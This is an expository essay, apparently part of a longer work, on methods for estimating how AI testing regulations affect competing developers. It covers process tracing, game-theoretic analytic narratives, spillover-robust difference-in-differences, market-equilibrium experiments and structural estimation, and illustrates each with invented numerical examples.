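Lancieri and colleagues describe the wider contest as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct inside its borders. Companies then comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity to a country with looser rules while still hoping to serve the original market. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law across borders. They put the word "model" in quotation marks, and the game has no payoffs or equations, so it is more useful for listing possible outcomes than for predicting their extent.

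The list is still useful for planning a comparison, because evasion biases the results differently from the Brussels effect. Google scanned the books for Google Books in the US, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and so avoided copyright liability in Europe while Europeans could still use the service. AI companies may have a similar reason to train models outside the EU, because it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training done abroad. If a company moves one training run from Europe to America, the European count falls by one and the American count rises by one, so the difference between them changes by two even though the total number of runs in the world stays the same.

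Governments also react to one another. In the global version of the game, companies that move share the gains with their host countries, which encourages those countries to keep their rules loose. Lancieri and colleagues say that Ireland's light rules and low taxes prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. They also say technology companies used the international AI race to press California's governor into vetoing a safety bill in 2024. In a plain-language summary of their article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret a 2025 executive order that withdrew earlier US safety measures as a signal meant to attract AI investment. If strict European rules made that signal more valuable, American policy would have been different without the EU law.

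The article argues that the Brussels effect is unlikely to take hold for AI, because governments increasingly treat the technology as a matter of national security and won't let another power write the rules. It predicts fragmented regulation with occasional bursts of cooperation. That would make the case in the second row of the table more common, which helps the comparison a little. But two countries with very different laws are still not independent cases if each wrote its law to gain an advantage over the other.

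### Why an effective rule may produce no fines

Counts of enforcement actions, such as fines, are a poor measure of what a law achieves. Researchers who give up on comparing outcomes might still use them, because fines are public, dated and easy to add up.

Suppose ten companies would gain 1 million, 2 million and so on up to 10 million dollars by skipping a required test. The regulator catches and fines half of the companies that skip it. A company that thinks only about money will skip the test if it gains more than half the fine.

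With a fine of 5 million, the expected penalty is 2.5 million. Eight companies skip the test and the regulator fines about four of them. With a fine of 11 million, five companies skip and the regulator issues two or three fines. With a fine of 21 million, nobody skips, so there are no fines. There are also no fines when there is no law, so the number of fines can't distinguish the law that changed all ten companies' behaviour from having no law.

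Zero fines could mean that the threat of penalties is deterring violations or that the regulator isn't enforcing the rule. Telling these apart requires knowing what companies expected to happen if they broke the rule, which a list of penalties doesn't show.

The same problem applies to the three-step game. Lancieri and colleagues note that companies may comply because they expect the government to extend its law to cover any evasion. The government then never needs to pass the extension, so anyone looking for the law's effect in later, tougher legislation wouldn't find it.

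### Looking inside the decision

Researchers can use process tracing to study the expectations directly. They use documents and testimony from inside a case to check whether a proposed cause led to the outcome through the predicted steps.

There is a strong case for tracing decisions at AI developers, because only a few companies matter and a fairly small group at each decides when to release a model. Those people write memos, hold meetings on recorded dates and sometimes testify under oath. Interference is also much less of a problem. Company B's influence on company A spoils a comparison between the two, but a researcher doing a case study can read what A's managers said about that influence.

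Timing alone can rule out an explanation. In a chapter of the 1998 book *Analytic Narratives*, Margaret Levi asked why several Western states stopped letting men buy their way out of military service in the nineteenth century. Historians had often credited democratization. Mongin (2018), in *Analytic Narratives*, explains that some of the reforms came before universal suffrage and some after, so democratization can't fully explain them. Similarly, a rule can't explain why a company postponed a launch if the company learned about the rule only afterward.

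Political scientists sort such evidence into four kinds of test, named by Stephen Van Evera, according to how likely the evidence is if the explanation is true and how likely it is if the explanation is false. For simplicity, suppose a developer delayed a release because of either the rule or a rival's behaviour, but not both, and a researcher initially thinks the two equally likely. Bayes' rule gives how far each finding should move that 50 percent. The probabilities below are invented.

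| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the rule was the reason | Chance if the rival was | Belief in the rule if found | Belief if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company hired more lawyers that quarter | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | Managers knew of the rule before they chose the date | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | An engineer's e-mail blames the delay on unfinished legal tests | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
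| Doubly decisive | Full minutes of the meeting that set the date give the rule as the reason | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

An explanation that fails a hoop test is ruled out, but many false explanations pass. Finding a smoking gun comes close to proving an explanation, while not finding one is only weak evidence against it, because most engineers don't put such evidence in an e-mail. One well-chosen document can therefore be more conclusive than a dozen weak ones, so a study of one company can be informative even though a regression with one data point isn't.

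*Qualitative Investigation of Theoretical Models* (Lorentzen, Fravel and Paine, 2016) argues that process tracing can be as convincing as a statistical test, and sometimes more useful, because it checks *how* a cause worked. It cites research by Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman on a theory that unequal democracies collapse because the rich want to escape redistribution. Haggard and Kaufman studied seven collapses in highly unequal countries and found evidence in only two that elites had acted to stop redistribution. That finding would undermine the theory even if inequality and collapse were strongly correlated.

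Suppose a rule binds company B, B slows down, and its rival A then slows down because B did. A researcher who reads only A's documents will see only that A was responding to B, and will wrongly conclude that the rule had nothing to do with A's delay. The rule caused that delay through a spillover, which the researcher can find only by checking B's records for why B slowed down.

### What a game adds to the story

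Some of the most important causes are events that people expected and avoided, such as a fine that nobody pays because everyone complies. A researcher who looks only for traces of what happened can miss these causes. Game theory helps because solving a game means working out what every player would do at every point, including the points that play never reaches, which game theorists call *off the equilibrium path*.

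*Analytic Narratives*, by Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast, is the best-known attempt to combine a game with a case history. Each chapter tells the story of a political institution and analyses the incentives of the people in it, usually with a formal game. Mongin stresses that the narrative is meant to be part of the explanation, as well as a source of facts for the model to fit.

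Greif's chapter is about medieval Genoa, where elected consuls ruled from 1096 to 1194. Its leading clans kept the peace until 1164 and then fought a civil war for thirty years. From 1194 the city brought in an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern it, and the peace held. Greif wanted to know why adding this official made so much difference.

In Greif's game, one clan decides whether to challenge another, which then either fights back or gives way. The podestà joins the clan under attack if it fights, but colludes with the challenger if it gives way. The second clan therefore has good reason to fight back, since giving way would leave it facing the other two together. The first clan expects this, so it doesn't issue the challenge. This deterrence requires the podestà's pay and military strength to fall within certain ranges, which Greif can check against what historians know.

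When the game goes as predicted, no one fights. A historian who judged the podestà by the battles he fought would wrongly conclude that he did nothing, just as someone who judged a law by the fines imposed under it could miss the violations it deterred.

So the game says what to look for in the archive. Lorentzen and colleagues point out that writing one down forces the researcher to specify who could choose what, in what order, knowing what and wanting what. Each of these can then be checked. They pay particular attention to what people said about outcomes they feared and tried to avoid. (Hein Goemans and William Spaniel also advocate combining games with process tracing.)

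One of their examples is Germany's decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted submarine warfare. Goemans and Mark Fey had modeled how leaders with weak support at home take gambles that worsen their country's prospects on average, if the gambles raise the chance of the decisive victory they need to stay in office. Speeches, reports and negotiating records suggested that German leaders thought this way. They knew the submarines might bring the United States into the war, but believed they would lose their jobs after any peace they could get without using them.

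If A waits for the reason given in the release game, its planning papers should show that A expected B to match an early release and thought leading alone was worth much more than being matched. If the papers instead show that A thought B was a year behind, the game is wrong about why A waited, even though it correctly predicted that A would wait.

A game-theoretic model can also help researchers choose which case to study. Lorentzen and colleagues use the example of Thad Dunning's theory that oil wealth can protect democracy by paying for public services that the rich would otherwise have to fund. His theory and its main competitor make different predictions only where oil wealth and inequality are both high. Dunning studied Venezuela, which fits that description. For AI, a good case would be a company that came under a new rule just as its main rival sped up. If these companies tend to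 follow each other, we would expect the company to speed up if it was responding mainly to its rival, and to slow down if the rule had more influence. A case where the rule took effect in the same month that the rival postponed its own launch would be much less useful, because either event could explain a delay.

### Elster's criticism

The political theorist Jon Elster reviewed the book in *Rational Choice History: A Case of Excessive Ambition* (2000). According to Lorentzen and colleagues, his objections included that it assumed people behave rationally and that it treated each group like a single person with a single aim. The second objection also applies to AI developers, because a company's safety staff, product managers and investors can want different launch dates.

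*Analytic Narratives Revisited* (Bates, Greif and colleagues, 2000) defended the book that same year and welcomed the argument over method. It noted that people had long accepted rational choice models for behaviour that recurs often or can be put into numbers, but had thought it improper to use them on big, singular events, as the book had tried to do.

That defends the ambition but doesn't show that any particular assumption is harmless. Lorentzen and colleagues think Elster's complaints about simplification are unconstructive, because every theory simplifies. They also reject the book's own standard, that a model's assumptions should fit the facts, because no model's assumptions fit them fully. They propose that a criticism has force when the critic offers an assumption that is closer to the facts of the case and changes the conclusion.

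This seems like the right standard, and under it Elster's point about groups will matter for some companies and not for others. Treating a company as one actor loses little accuracy if the chief executive sets the launch date after hearing everyone out. But if the safety team can block a launch, treating the company as one actor could hide the whole effect of a rule. A law might work by giving that team a legal argument that wins the internal dispute, even if the executives never worry about a fine.

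### What company records leave out

Company records are private, and outsiders mostly see what lawsuits, official inquiries or leaks reveal. This makes failing to find a document much weaker evidence, without weakening the evidence from a document that is found. Suppose only one in ten of the engineer's e-mails in the table would ever become public. Finding one would still raise belief in the rule to 94 percent, but failing to find one would now lower it only from 50 to 49 percent.

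Companies also explain their decisions in ways that suit them. Apple and Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment when they withheld AI models from Europe, and Lancieri and colleagues treat such announcements partly as threats that accompany lobbying. The companies may well have been sincere, but a firm with a late product and a law it dislikes has good reason to blame the law, so such an announcement is at best weak evidence that the law caused the delay.

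Lorentzen and colleagues accept that people choose what they say strategically, but they would still use statements as evidence and correct for the speaker's motives, unlike Bates and his co-authors, whom they cite as dismissing such evidence. Leaders may also have good reasons never to admit what they were doing, so the lack of an admission doesn't prove they weren't doing it. People tend to speak more freely after they leave their posts. Hans Blix, for example, later admitted to having obscured important information when he reported on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council. Former employees of an AI company could be useful in the same way, although some will have grievances against the company or own shares in it.

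For a regulator, the most serious limitation of tracing decisions is that even good documents can show that a rule changed a decision without showing by how much. Bennett and Braumoeller (2022), in *Where the Model Frequently Meets the Road*, argue that formal, statistical and case-study researchers can often combine their methods by relaxing the default assumptions that keep them apart. Researchers could then use a case study to establish that a rule affected a developer through its rival, and other data to estimate the size of the effect.

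Some documents do contain a number, but which effect it measures depends on when the document was written. In the invented market with complements, a plan that A drew up on the day the rule arrived would show the direct effect of 3 weeks, and a plan from a year later would show the partial rule's equilibrium effect of 4 weeks. Neither plan would show the 6 weeks that a universal rule would add.

The researcher needs to know how A responds to B. A planning memo might contain a statement of this, for instance that A can take one more week if B takes two more. This would be direct evidence of the slope of 0.5 that the regression estimated incorrectly, and game theory gives the researcher a reason to look for such off-path statements. But it would be one company's plan for a situation that hadn't arisen, and its managers might act differently if it did.

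## Research designs that measure effects on rivals

Company records rarely show how large an effect was, and researchers usually measure its size by comparing firms. Many statisticians and economists think these comparisons can still work despite interference between firms, as long as researchers don't assume rivals are unaffected. Researchers decide in advance which rivals a rule might affect, put them in a separate group, and estimate the effect on them too. The estimand then changes from "the effect of the rule" to something narrower, such as the effect on a firm of having its closest competitor regulated.

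These designs are attractive because the researcher doesn't have to specify what the firms want or how they reason. But they all require some assumption about who affects whom.

### Summarising which rivals are regulated

If each of five developers may or may not be regulated, each developer has 32 potential outcomes. An *exposure mapping* reduces that number by assuming that a developer's outcome depends only on whether it is regulated and on some summary of which rivals are. If the summary is whether its closest rival is regulated, a developer has four potential outcomes. If the summary is the number of regulated rivals, which can run from zero to four, it has ten.

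Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, describes three common mappings. One records only whether there is any treated unit within a set distance, which suits new libraries, since a second library nearby adds little. Another counts the treated units nearby, which suits wholesale stores if each new opening brings more business to the area. The third gives each treated unit less weight the further away it is:

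exposure of i = Σ D_j e^(−α d(i,j))

Here D_j is 1 if unit j is treated and 0 otherwise, d(i,j) is the distance between i and j, and α sets how quickly influence fades with distance. If α is 1, a treated unit at distance 0.5 adds 0.61 to the exposure and one at distance 3 adds 0.05. For AI developers, the distance could be the share of customers they don't have in common, or how many months apart their best models are.

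These mappings summarise which rivals are regulated, but developers respond to what their rivals do. Suppose B watches only A, and A watches only C. A rule on C changes A's testing, which then changes B's. A mapping that records only whether A is regulated would give B an exposure of zero. Menzel argues that when units respond to one another's behaviour, researchers should expect any conventional exposure mapping to be wrong, because the effects pass through responses that nobody has measured.

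### Randomising whole markets

The researcher can avoid most of this by finding markets that don't affect one another and randomising the rule across them. If there were a hundred separate copies of the invented market of two developers (with strategic complements), a regulator could bind both developers in fifty of them and neither in the rest. Average testing time would differ by 6 weeks between the two groups, which is the effect of a universal rule. The researcher wouldn't need to know how the developers respond to each other, and would have to assume only that the markets don't affect one another.

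Search keywords in internet advertising are almost separate markets, because the auction format for one keyword hardly affects what advertisers bid for others. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2020) describes experiments that vary the format by keyword instead of by advertiser. A more elaborate version is *two-stage randomisation*, in which the researcher randomly chooses what share of each market to treat, and then whom to treat. Development economists have used it across local labour markets to see how a programme's effects change as more people take part.

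Randomising whole markets makes the sample much smaller. Wager and Xu point out that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has at most 100 observations if it randomises by country. Frontier AI developers compete in something close to a single world market, so this design would leave one observation.

### Regulated, exposed and distant firms

Difference-in-differences can be repaired in a similar spirit. The analyst sorts firms into those the rule binds, those it might affect through competition, and those too distant to be affected, and then uses only the distant ones as the comparison group:

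change in firm i = common drift + β (if regulated) + δ (if exposed) + error

Butts proves that this removes all the bias from β as an estimate of the effect of the rule as it stands on the firms it binds, if the exposed group includes every unregulated firm that the rule affects. The analyst needs to know how far the spillovers could reach, but not how they spread. Splitting the exposed firms into rings by distance also shows where the spillovers occur. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* uses the same design to check whether they fade, vanish or change sign at greater distances.

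Suppose the invented market has a third developer, C, which sells to different customers and doesn't respond to A or B. Background drift adds a week to everyone's testing, so after the rule on A, testing has risen by 5 weeks at A, 3 at B and 1 at C. Subtracting C's change gives the correct effects of 4 weeks for A and 2 for B. With the drift removed, the analyst can also divide 2 by 4 to get the slope of 0.5, and use it to calculate that a universal rule would add 6 weeks.

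Now suppose C does respond a little, and the rule leads it to test for one more week. The estimates fall to 3 and 1, and the slope appears to be one-third. The predicted effect of a universal rule falls from 6 weeks to 4, so a one-week error about C's response produces a two-week error in the prediction.

These designs therefore depend on finding a firm far enough away to be unaffected. Butts gives the example of Empowerment Zones, a US federal programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues compared the zones with areas that had applied and been rejected, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko compared the zones with areas less than 1,000 feet outside the boundary and found no significant effect. Butts explains that both results could be right if the zones also helped the neighbourhoods just outside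 them.

An AI developer's closest rivals are the firms most like it, but they are also the firms most likely to be affected when it is regulated. A company that makes software for reading X-rays may not compete with a frontier developer, but there is little reason to think its testing would have followed the same trend. Butts notes that the design fails when shocks in one place reach units far away, as when a shock to New York's economy affects San Francisco's.

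### When rivals interact through a price

Some researchers accept that everyone affects everyone else, and look for a single channel that carries the influence. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Xu and Wager, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review*, uses prices as that channel. Its method is designed for researchers who have access to only one market, or a few, and so can't randomise across markets.

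The paper's supplemental appendix describes a simulation based on a remote village in the Philippines, where some families receive a cash grant and spend part of it on a perishable food that their children need. In the example below, the food is eggs and the numbers are invented.

Families with the grant buy 2 more eggs a week at any given price, and each of their children eats 1 more. If every family got the grant, the village would run short of eggs and the price would rise. Suppose each one-peso rise in the price lowers *excess demand*, meaning purchases minus sales, by 4 eggs a week per family. The price then has to rise by half a peso to clear the market. If each child eats 1.2 fewer eggs a week for every peso the price rises, the half-peso rise reduces the grant's benefit to each child from 1 egg a week to 0.4.

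An ordinary randomised trial in the village would show a benefit of 1 egg. Families with and without the grant pay the same price, so the harm from the price rise is equal in both groups and cancels out of the comparison. Munro, Wager and Xu explain in a 2023 draft how to estimate this missing harm.

The key assumption is that a family's outcome depends only on its own treatment and on market prices. A neighbour's grant affects the family only by raising the price of eggs. Prices then serve as the exposure mapping.

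As the number of buyers and sellers grows, the price settles near a fixed value that no single family can noticeably change. The *average direct effect* is the difference the grant makes to the family that gets it, and in a large market it equals the effect with the price held fixed. Comparing treated and untreated families estimates this effect correctly, so the 1 egg is a correct estimate of the direct effect, but a government planning to treat everybody needs a different number.

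The *average indirect effect* is what one family's grant does to everyone else, added up. Each grant moves the price by a tiny amount, but the change falls on so many families that the sum doesn't vanish. For one good, it equals

−(effect of price on outcome ÷ effect of price on excess demand) × effect of treatment on excess demand

or −(−1.2 ÷ −4) × 2 = −0.6.

The trial already shows the last term, since families with the grant buy 2 more eggs. It can't show how families respond to price, because they all pay the same price. So the experimenter changes the price each family pays by a small random amount, up or down. If families charged a tenth of a peso extra reduce their excess demand by 0.4 eggs and their children eat 0.12 fewer, the ratio in brackets is 0.3. The experimenter keeps the changes small and balanced around zero so that they don't shift the market price.

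The two effects sum to 0.4, which is the effect of making everyone slightly more likely to receive the grant. In general, this sum only approximates the difference between treating everyone and treating no one, but in this example it is exact because all the responses are linear.

If a known algorithm runs the market, the researcher can sometimes do without the price changes. Munro (2026), in *Causal Inference under Interference through Designed Markets*, studies the Chilean system that assigns children to public schools and estimates the effect of giving families information about school quality. The estimated increase in low-income families' access to good schools is nearly 1.5 percentage points if spillovers are ignored, but 0.5 points if the limited number of places at good schools is taken into account. Munro gets the second figure by working out how families would apply with and without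 the information and running a version of the assignment procedure on those applications.

### What could play the part of price among AI developers

No central algorithm decides how long AI developers test their models. To apply the price method, a researcher would need a number that every developer responds to, that is the only channel through which developers influence one another, and that the researcher can adjust slightly for each firm separately.

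The price of computing power fits part of this description. If a testing rule makes a regulated developer rent more chips, chip prices rise and other customers cut back. A cloud company with thousands of customers could measure how much they cut back by very slightly varying the prices it charges each of them. But most of the concern about racing is that developers respond to their rivals directly, rather than to chip prices, as when a developer shortens its tests because a rival is about to release a better model.

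The capability of the best available model is closer to what developers care about. All of them can observe it, and it plausibly affects how much each one hurries. But an experimenter can't vary it slightly from one developer to another, and a single release by a leading firm can change it for everyone. Munro and colleagues assume that participants respond to the market price they expect and not to any particular competitor's strategy. That assumption fits poorly in a market of five developers who read one another's announcements and can respond to particular rivals.

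The method also needs a market large enough that one participant has little effect on it. With five firms, regulating one developer would shift the "price" that all five face, so the plain comparison would no longer hold that "price" fixed.

### What an experiment shows without a model of the market

Menzel studies how much a randomised experiment can show when units respond to one another's outcomes and the researcher assumes very little about how they respond. The researcher knows which units are connected and how likely each treatment assignment was, and gives more weight to outcomes from less likely assignments. With enough units, this weighting recovers the average effect on a unit of changing its own or its neighbours' treatment while all other units' treatments stay as they were in the experiment.

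Menzel calls these *contingent* effects because a different draw might have produced different ones. They are real causal effects even if the exposure mapping is wrong, but they don't generally provide the effect of treating everyone.

One of his examples is a school where 20 percent of students always smoke and the other 80 percent are followers, who smoke only if more than half of their schoolmates do. A treatment stops any follower who gets it from smoking. If there is more than one equilibrium, the students end up in the one with the most smokers, so without treatment everybody smokes. If a researcher treats half of the followers, the smoking rate falls to 60 percent, which is still high enough to keep the untreated followers smoking. The researcher would find that the treatment works on every treated follower.

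If the programme treated three-quarters of the followers, at most 40 percent of students would still smoke. Because that is less than half, the untreated followers would stop too, and the rate would drop to 20 percent. A researcher who ran this experiment would find no difference between treated and untreated students, although the programme had cut smoking by 80 percentage points. Neither experiment shows where the tipping point lies. The same could happen with AI developers if some will publish their safety tests only when most of their rivals do.

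Stronger assumptions about how units respond to each other allow broader predictions. If every unit responds linearly to its neighbours with the same slope, researchers can calculate the effect of treating everyone from the local effects. If responses are smooth but differ between units, researchers can still recover weighted averages of the slopes, but the weights are generally unknown and the results hold only near the current equilibrium. Menzel shows that a small policy's effect is typically a sum of spillovers over increasingly wide circles of neighbours, and the spillovers in the outer circles are hard to estimate.

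### The missing intercept

The egg price and the sudden halt to smoking affected treated and untreated units alike, so comparing the two groups could not reveal their effects. Macroeconomists call this the *missing intercept* problem. *Evaluating Local Policies in Centralized Markets* (Arkhangelsky and Rutgers, 2025) applies the idea to markets with a central allocation system. In the paper's example, a subsidy brings more applicants to a university with a fixed number of places, which raises the admission cutoff for everyone, including applicants who never got the subsidy.

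The name comes from regression. If the analyst plots each firm's change in testing against whether the rule binds it, the slope of the fitted line is the gap between regulated and unregulated firms, and the intercept is the change at the unregulated ones. The analyst can see the intercept but can't tell how much of it the rule caused.

An example with five developers shows how much this can hide. Each developer responds to the average of the other four with a slope of 0.5, the rule directly adds 3 weeks, and nothing else changes.

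| Developers under the rule | Rise at each regulated developer | Rise at each unregulated developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 4.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 6.00 | – | – |

The gap in testing between regulated and unregulated developers is the same however many developers the rule binds. Each additional regulated developer raises every other developer's testing by two-thirds of a week, and all of that increase goes into the intercept. An analyst who compares the two groups will therefore always get 2.67 weeks, and making the estimate more precise will not bring it closer to 6.

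To recover the missing part, the analyst needs to observe the market with different numbers of firms regulated. The analyst can compare different markets, as in two-stage randomisation, or the same market at different times, as in a *switchback* experiment, which turns a policy on and off. Arkhangelsky and Rutgers warn that such designs can be expensive, hard to interpret when the settings differ, and statistically weak when there are few settings. Their own method needs only one setting, but it requires a known allocation rule and covers only small adjustments to an existing policy, such as a slightly larger subsidy.

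### Five developers and one draw

Suppose a regulator did agree to experiment and chose one of the five developers at random. This market has 5 × 32 = 160 potential outcomes, and the regulator would observe five of them, one for each developer.

An exposure mapping is of limited help here. Even if rivals matter only through how many of them are regulated, the experiment produces one regulated developer with no regulated rivals and four unregulated developers with one regulated rival each. The effect of a universal rule is the difference in outcomes between a regulated developer with four regulated rivals and an unregulated developer with none, and the experiment produces neither situation.

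An experiment that regulates one of five developers, drawn at random, also can't provide strong evidence that the rule did anything. In a *randomisation test*, the analyst assumes that the rule had no effect on anyone, so each developer's testing would have changed by the same amount whichever developer the regulator drew. The p-value is then the probability of drawing a developer whose change was at least as large as the one observed. If the regulated developer had the largest rise of the five, the p-value is 1/5. The experiment can't produce a smaller one, even if that developer's testing went up tenfold, and researchers usually want 1/20 or less.

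If the regulator draws two of the five developers instead of one, there are ten possible pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. Binding all five allows only one assignment, so the p-value is always 1. The regulator could instead make a fresh draw each year, and if the regulated developer ranked first in both of two years, the p-value would be 1/25. But this works only if the effects of the first year's rule have worn off before the second draw, and a company that has built a testing team and published its methods won't necessarily go back to its old habits. These designs also require choosing companies by lot, which real legislatures don't do.

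### Looking for more data

Researchers could study units that are more numerous than developers. Thousands of businesses build products on AI models, and each developer sells several products in many countries.

Comparing separate markets works well for rules that bind the users of AI. A rule on hospitals that use diagnostic software could vary across regions, and most hospitals compete only with others nearby. The approach is less useful for rules on developers. A researcher could compare a thousand customers of the regulated developer with a thousand customers of its rival, but they would all depend on decisions made at two companies. If both companies now test for longer, the change affects every customer, so the comparison misses it. Product lines that share an underlying model have a similar problem, because one round of testing may cover all of them.

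Regional markets are useful for studying choices that developers make region by region, such as when to launch a product or which features to switch off. Researchers can learn little from them about testing that a developer does once for the whole world.

Researchers can also measure the same few firms more often, using daily or weekly outcomes such as software updates or prices. This helps show exactly when something changed. But a thousand daily readings after one rule still provide evidence about only that rule, and they may come too early to show its long-term effect. Toulis and Parkes (2015), in *Long-term Causal Effects of Interventions in Multiagent Economic Mechanisms*, give the example of an auction house that raises its minimum price. Revenue might rise at first and later fall as bidders adjust their bids or leave for another auction.

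Early data on the two invented developers would likewise miss B's response and the effect of that response on A. Toulis and Parkes estimate long-run effects from early data by modelling how players behave and how that behaviour changes. They demonstrate the method on a laboratory game with forty players, twenty in each of two versions. The method can work with enough early data, but it gives up the main advantage of these designs, which is that they don't require a model of the players' behaviour.

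The most cautious approach is to report a range instead of a single number. If developers always test for between 0 and 20 weeks, and all of them would test for 4 weeks without a rule, a universal rule must change testing by between −4 and +16 weeks. This range is valid but too wide to be useful, because the rule could either shorten or lengthen testing.

Assumptions about how developers respond to one another narrow the range of possible effects. Suppose the difference-in-differences estimate in the two-developer market is 2 weeks. If the slope is between 0 and 0.5, a universal rule adds between 2 and 6 weeks. A regulator who needs the rule to add at least 2 weeks could act on that range without knowing more. If the slope might be as low as −0.5, the range starts at about 0.7 weeks, and if it might be as high as 0.8, the range extends to 18 weeks. Bounds can therefore settle a policy question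 when people agree on the direction and rough strength of developers' responses, but this is one of the main things they disagree about.

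## Estimating the game that developers play

Nobody has observed a testing rule that binds every frontier developer, so its effect can't be measured directly. Any estimate has to combine data from other situations with a model of how developers would respond to such a rule. Economists who build structural models argue that this model should be explicit. They have a strong case, because people who claim to do without a model usually rely on an unstated one. For example, suppose an official sees that a partial rule added 4 weeks at A and so expects a universal rule to add 4 weeks everywhere. The official has assumed that developers don't respond to one another.

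### From observed choices to an untried rule

The analyst first specifies the game: who the players are, what each can choose, what each knows when choosing, and what payoff each gets from every combination of choices. The analyst then makes an assumption about how the choices fit together, usually that they form an equilibrium. Estimation means searching for the payoffs under which the observed choices would be an equilibrium. Finally, the analyst changes the regulation in the model, keeps the estimated payoffs, and solves the game again.

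We can do this by hand for the invented market with complements if we know that best responses are straight lines with the same slope b. As before, b is B's rise of 2 weeks under the partial rule divided by A's rise of 4, or 0.5. A's best response then gives 4 = 0.5 × 2 + r, so r is 3. Solving again with r applied to both developers gives the correct 6 weeks each.

But the calculation assumes that the rule affected B only through A's testing and that nothing else changed. Suppose public alarm in the same month also raised testing by 2 weeks at both developers, so that the total increases are 6 weeks at A and 4 at B. An analyst who doesn't know about the alarm will calculate that b is 4/6, or two-thirds, that r is 6 − (2/3) × 4 = 10/3, and that a universal rule would add (10/3)/(1/3) = 10 weeks. Difference-in-differences still gives 2 weeks. So the structural method estimates the right quantity,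 but its estimate is 4 weeks too high because of a shock that difference-in-differences would have removed.

Estimating b requires an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some variable directly affects one developer's payoff but not the other's. The rule on A qualifies if it changes what A gains from testing without changing what B gains at any given level of A's testing. B then responds to the rule only because A's testing changes. Public alarm doesn't qualify, because it affects both developers directly.

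Studying many rule changes would average out coincidences such as the alarm, but not a direct effect of the rule on B. Suppose B expects to be regulated next after seeing the law on A, and adds a week of testing to prepare, on top of its response to A's testing. Testing then rises by 4.67 weeks at A and 3.33 at B, and the same calculation gives a universal effect of 8 weeks instead of 6. This could easily happen with AI laws, since every developer follows the same bills.

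The equilibrium assumption can fail too. In *The Empirical Content of Models with Social Interactions*, Kline and Tamer (2011) show that an analyst who treats each observed choice as a best response to the other observed choices is assuming that the players are in equilibrium, do not choose at random, and know one another's payoffs. If B sets its testing schedule in January from a forecast of A's plans, and the forecast is wrong, B's testing is a best response to the forecast and not to what A did. Dividing B's change by A's will then give the wrong slope.

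### What the number of firms reveals about profits

Firms rarely disclose what they would earn in a different market, but economists can infer something about it from firms' decisions to enter a market or stay out. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, applied this idea to 202 isolated American towns. They counted the doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers in each town, and assumed that a firm opens if it can make a profit. On that assumption, a town with exactly three dentists can support three profitably but not four.

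In their model, the profit of each firm in a town with S residents and N firms is

Π_N = S V_N − F_N + ε

V_N is what a firm earns per resident before fixed costs, which falls as more firms share the town. F_N is the fixed cost of the Nth firm, and ε stands for everything about the town that affects profits but that the researchers can't see. If ε follows a normal distribution, the chance of finding exactly N firms is

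Φ(Π̄_N) − Φ(Π̄_{N+1})

where Π̄ is profit without ε and Φ converts it into the probability that profit is positive. The researchers look for the parameters that make the observed counts most likely.

If we set profit to zero and leave out ε, the smallest town that can support N firms has F_N/V_N residents. Bresnahan and Reiss estimated that a town needed about 500 people for its first druggist or tyre dealer, and between 700 and 900 for its first doctor or dentist.

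The market size needed to support each additional firm indicates how hard the firms compete. If one firm needs 2,000 customers, a cartel of four similar firms needs 8,000, but if competition cuts margins so far that each firm needs 4,000, the four need 16,000. When Bresnahan and Reiss assumed that all doctors had the same fixed costs, they found that the population needed per doctor rose by 56 percent with the second doctor, 11 percent with the third and 2 percent with the fourth. They concluded that in markets with up to five firms, almost all the change in competition comes when the second and third firms enter.

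That reading of the ratios is open to dispute. Grant, Kesternich and colleagues show in *Market Size and Competition* that, in standard models, the increase in the population needed per firm doesn't move steadily with the strength of competition. A small increase therefore need not mean that competition has barely changed.

Researchers can still solve the estimated game for a rule that no town has had. Suppose a dentist needs 800 residents to break even, and a hypothetical licensing rule raises fixed costs by a quarter. The threshold rises to 1,000, so towns with between 800 and 1,000 people lose their only dentist. This prediction uses differences between towns in place of data on the rule itself. Bresnahan and Reiss also assumed that firms in a town share one ε, which is more plausible for rural dentists than for AI developers, and they had data on 202 markets.

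### When firms have to guess what rivals will do

Developers usually know their own plans better than their rivals'. In a game of *incomplete information*, each firm has private reasons for its choice, and its rivals know only how likely each choice is. Bajari, Hong and colleagues (2006), in *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interaction*, estimate such games with an equation that extends the ordinary logit:

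σ_i = exp(s·β + δ Σ σ_j) / (1 + exp(s·β + δ Σ σ_j))

Here σ_i is the probability that firm i acts, for instance by entering a market. The term s·β is a weighted sum of conditions that everyone can see, Σ σ_j is the sum of the probabilities that firm i's rivals act, and δ is the effect of expecting a rival to act. Each firm's probability depends on the others', so the equations for all the firms must hold at once.

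A researcher can estimate a game between developers in two steps. The first is to measure how often each firm acts under different conditions, and the second is to run a logit that includes the rivals' estimated probabilities of acting as an explanatory variable. This works because firms in equilibrium have correct beliefs about one another, so the observed frequencies also measure what rivals expect. Bajari and his co-authors applied the method to stock analysts' recommendations on high-technology companies between 1998 and 2003, and found that strategic motives appeared to be important.

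Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to publish their safety tests before a release, with s·β at −1 and δ at 2. Each publishes half the time, since −1 + 2 × 0.5 is zero. If a rule on A alone adds 1 to its payoff from publishing, then in the new equilibrium A publishes 78 percent of the time and B 64 percent. If the rule applies to both, each publishes 84 percent of the time. An analyst who has seen only the rule on A can use it to estimate β and δ and then calculate the 84 percent.

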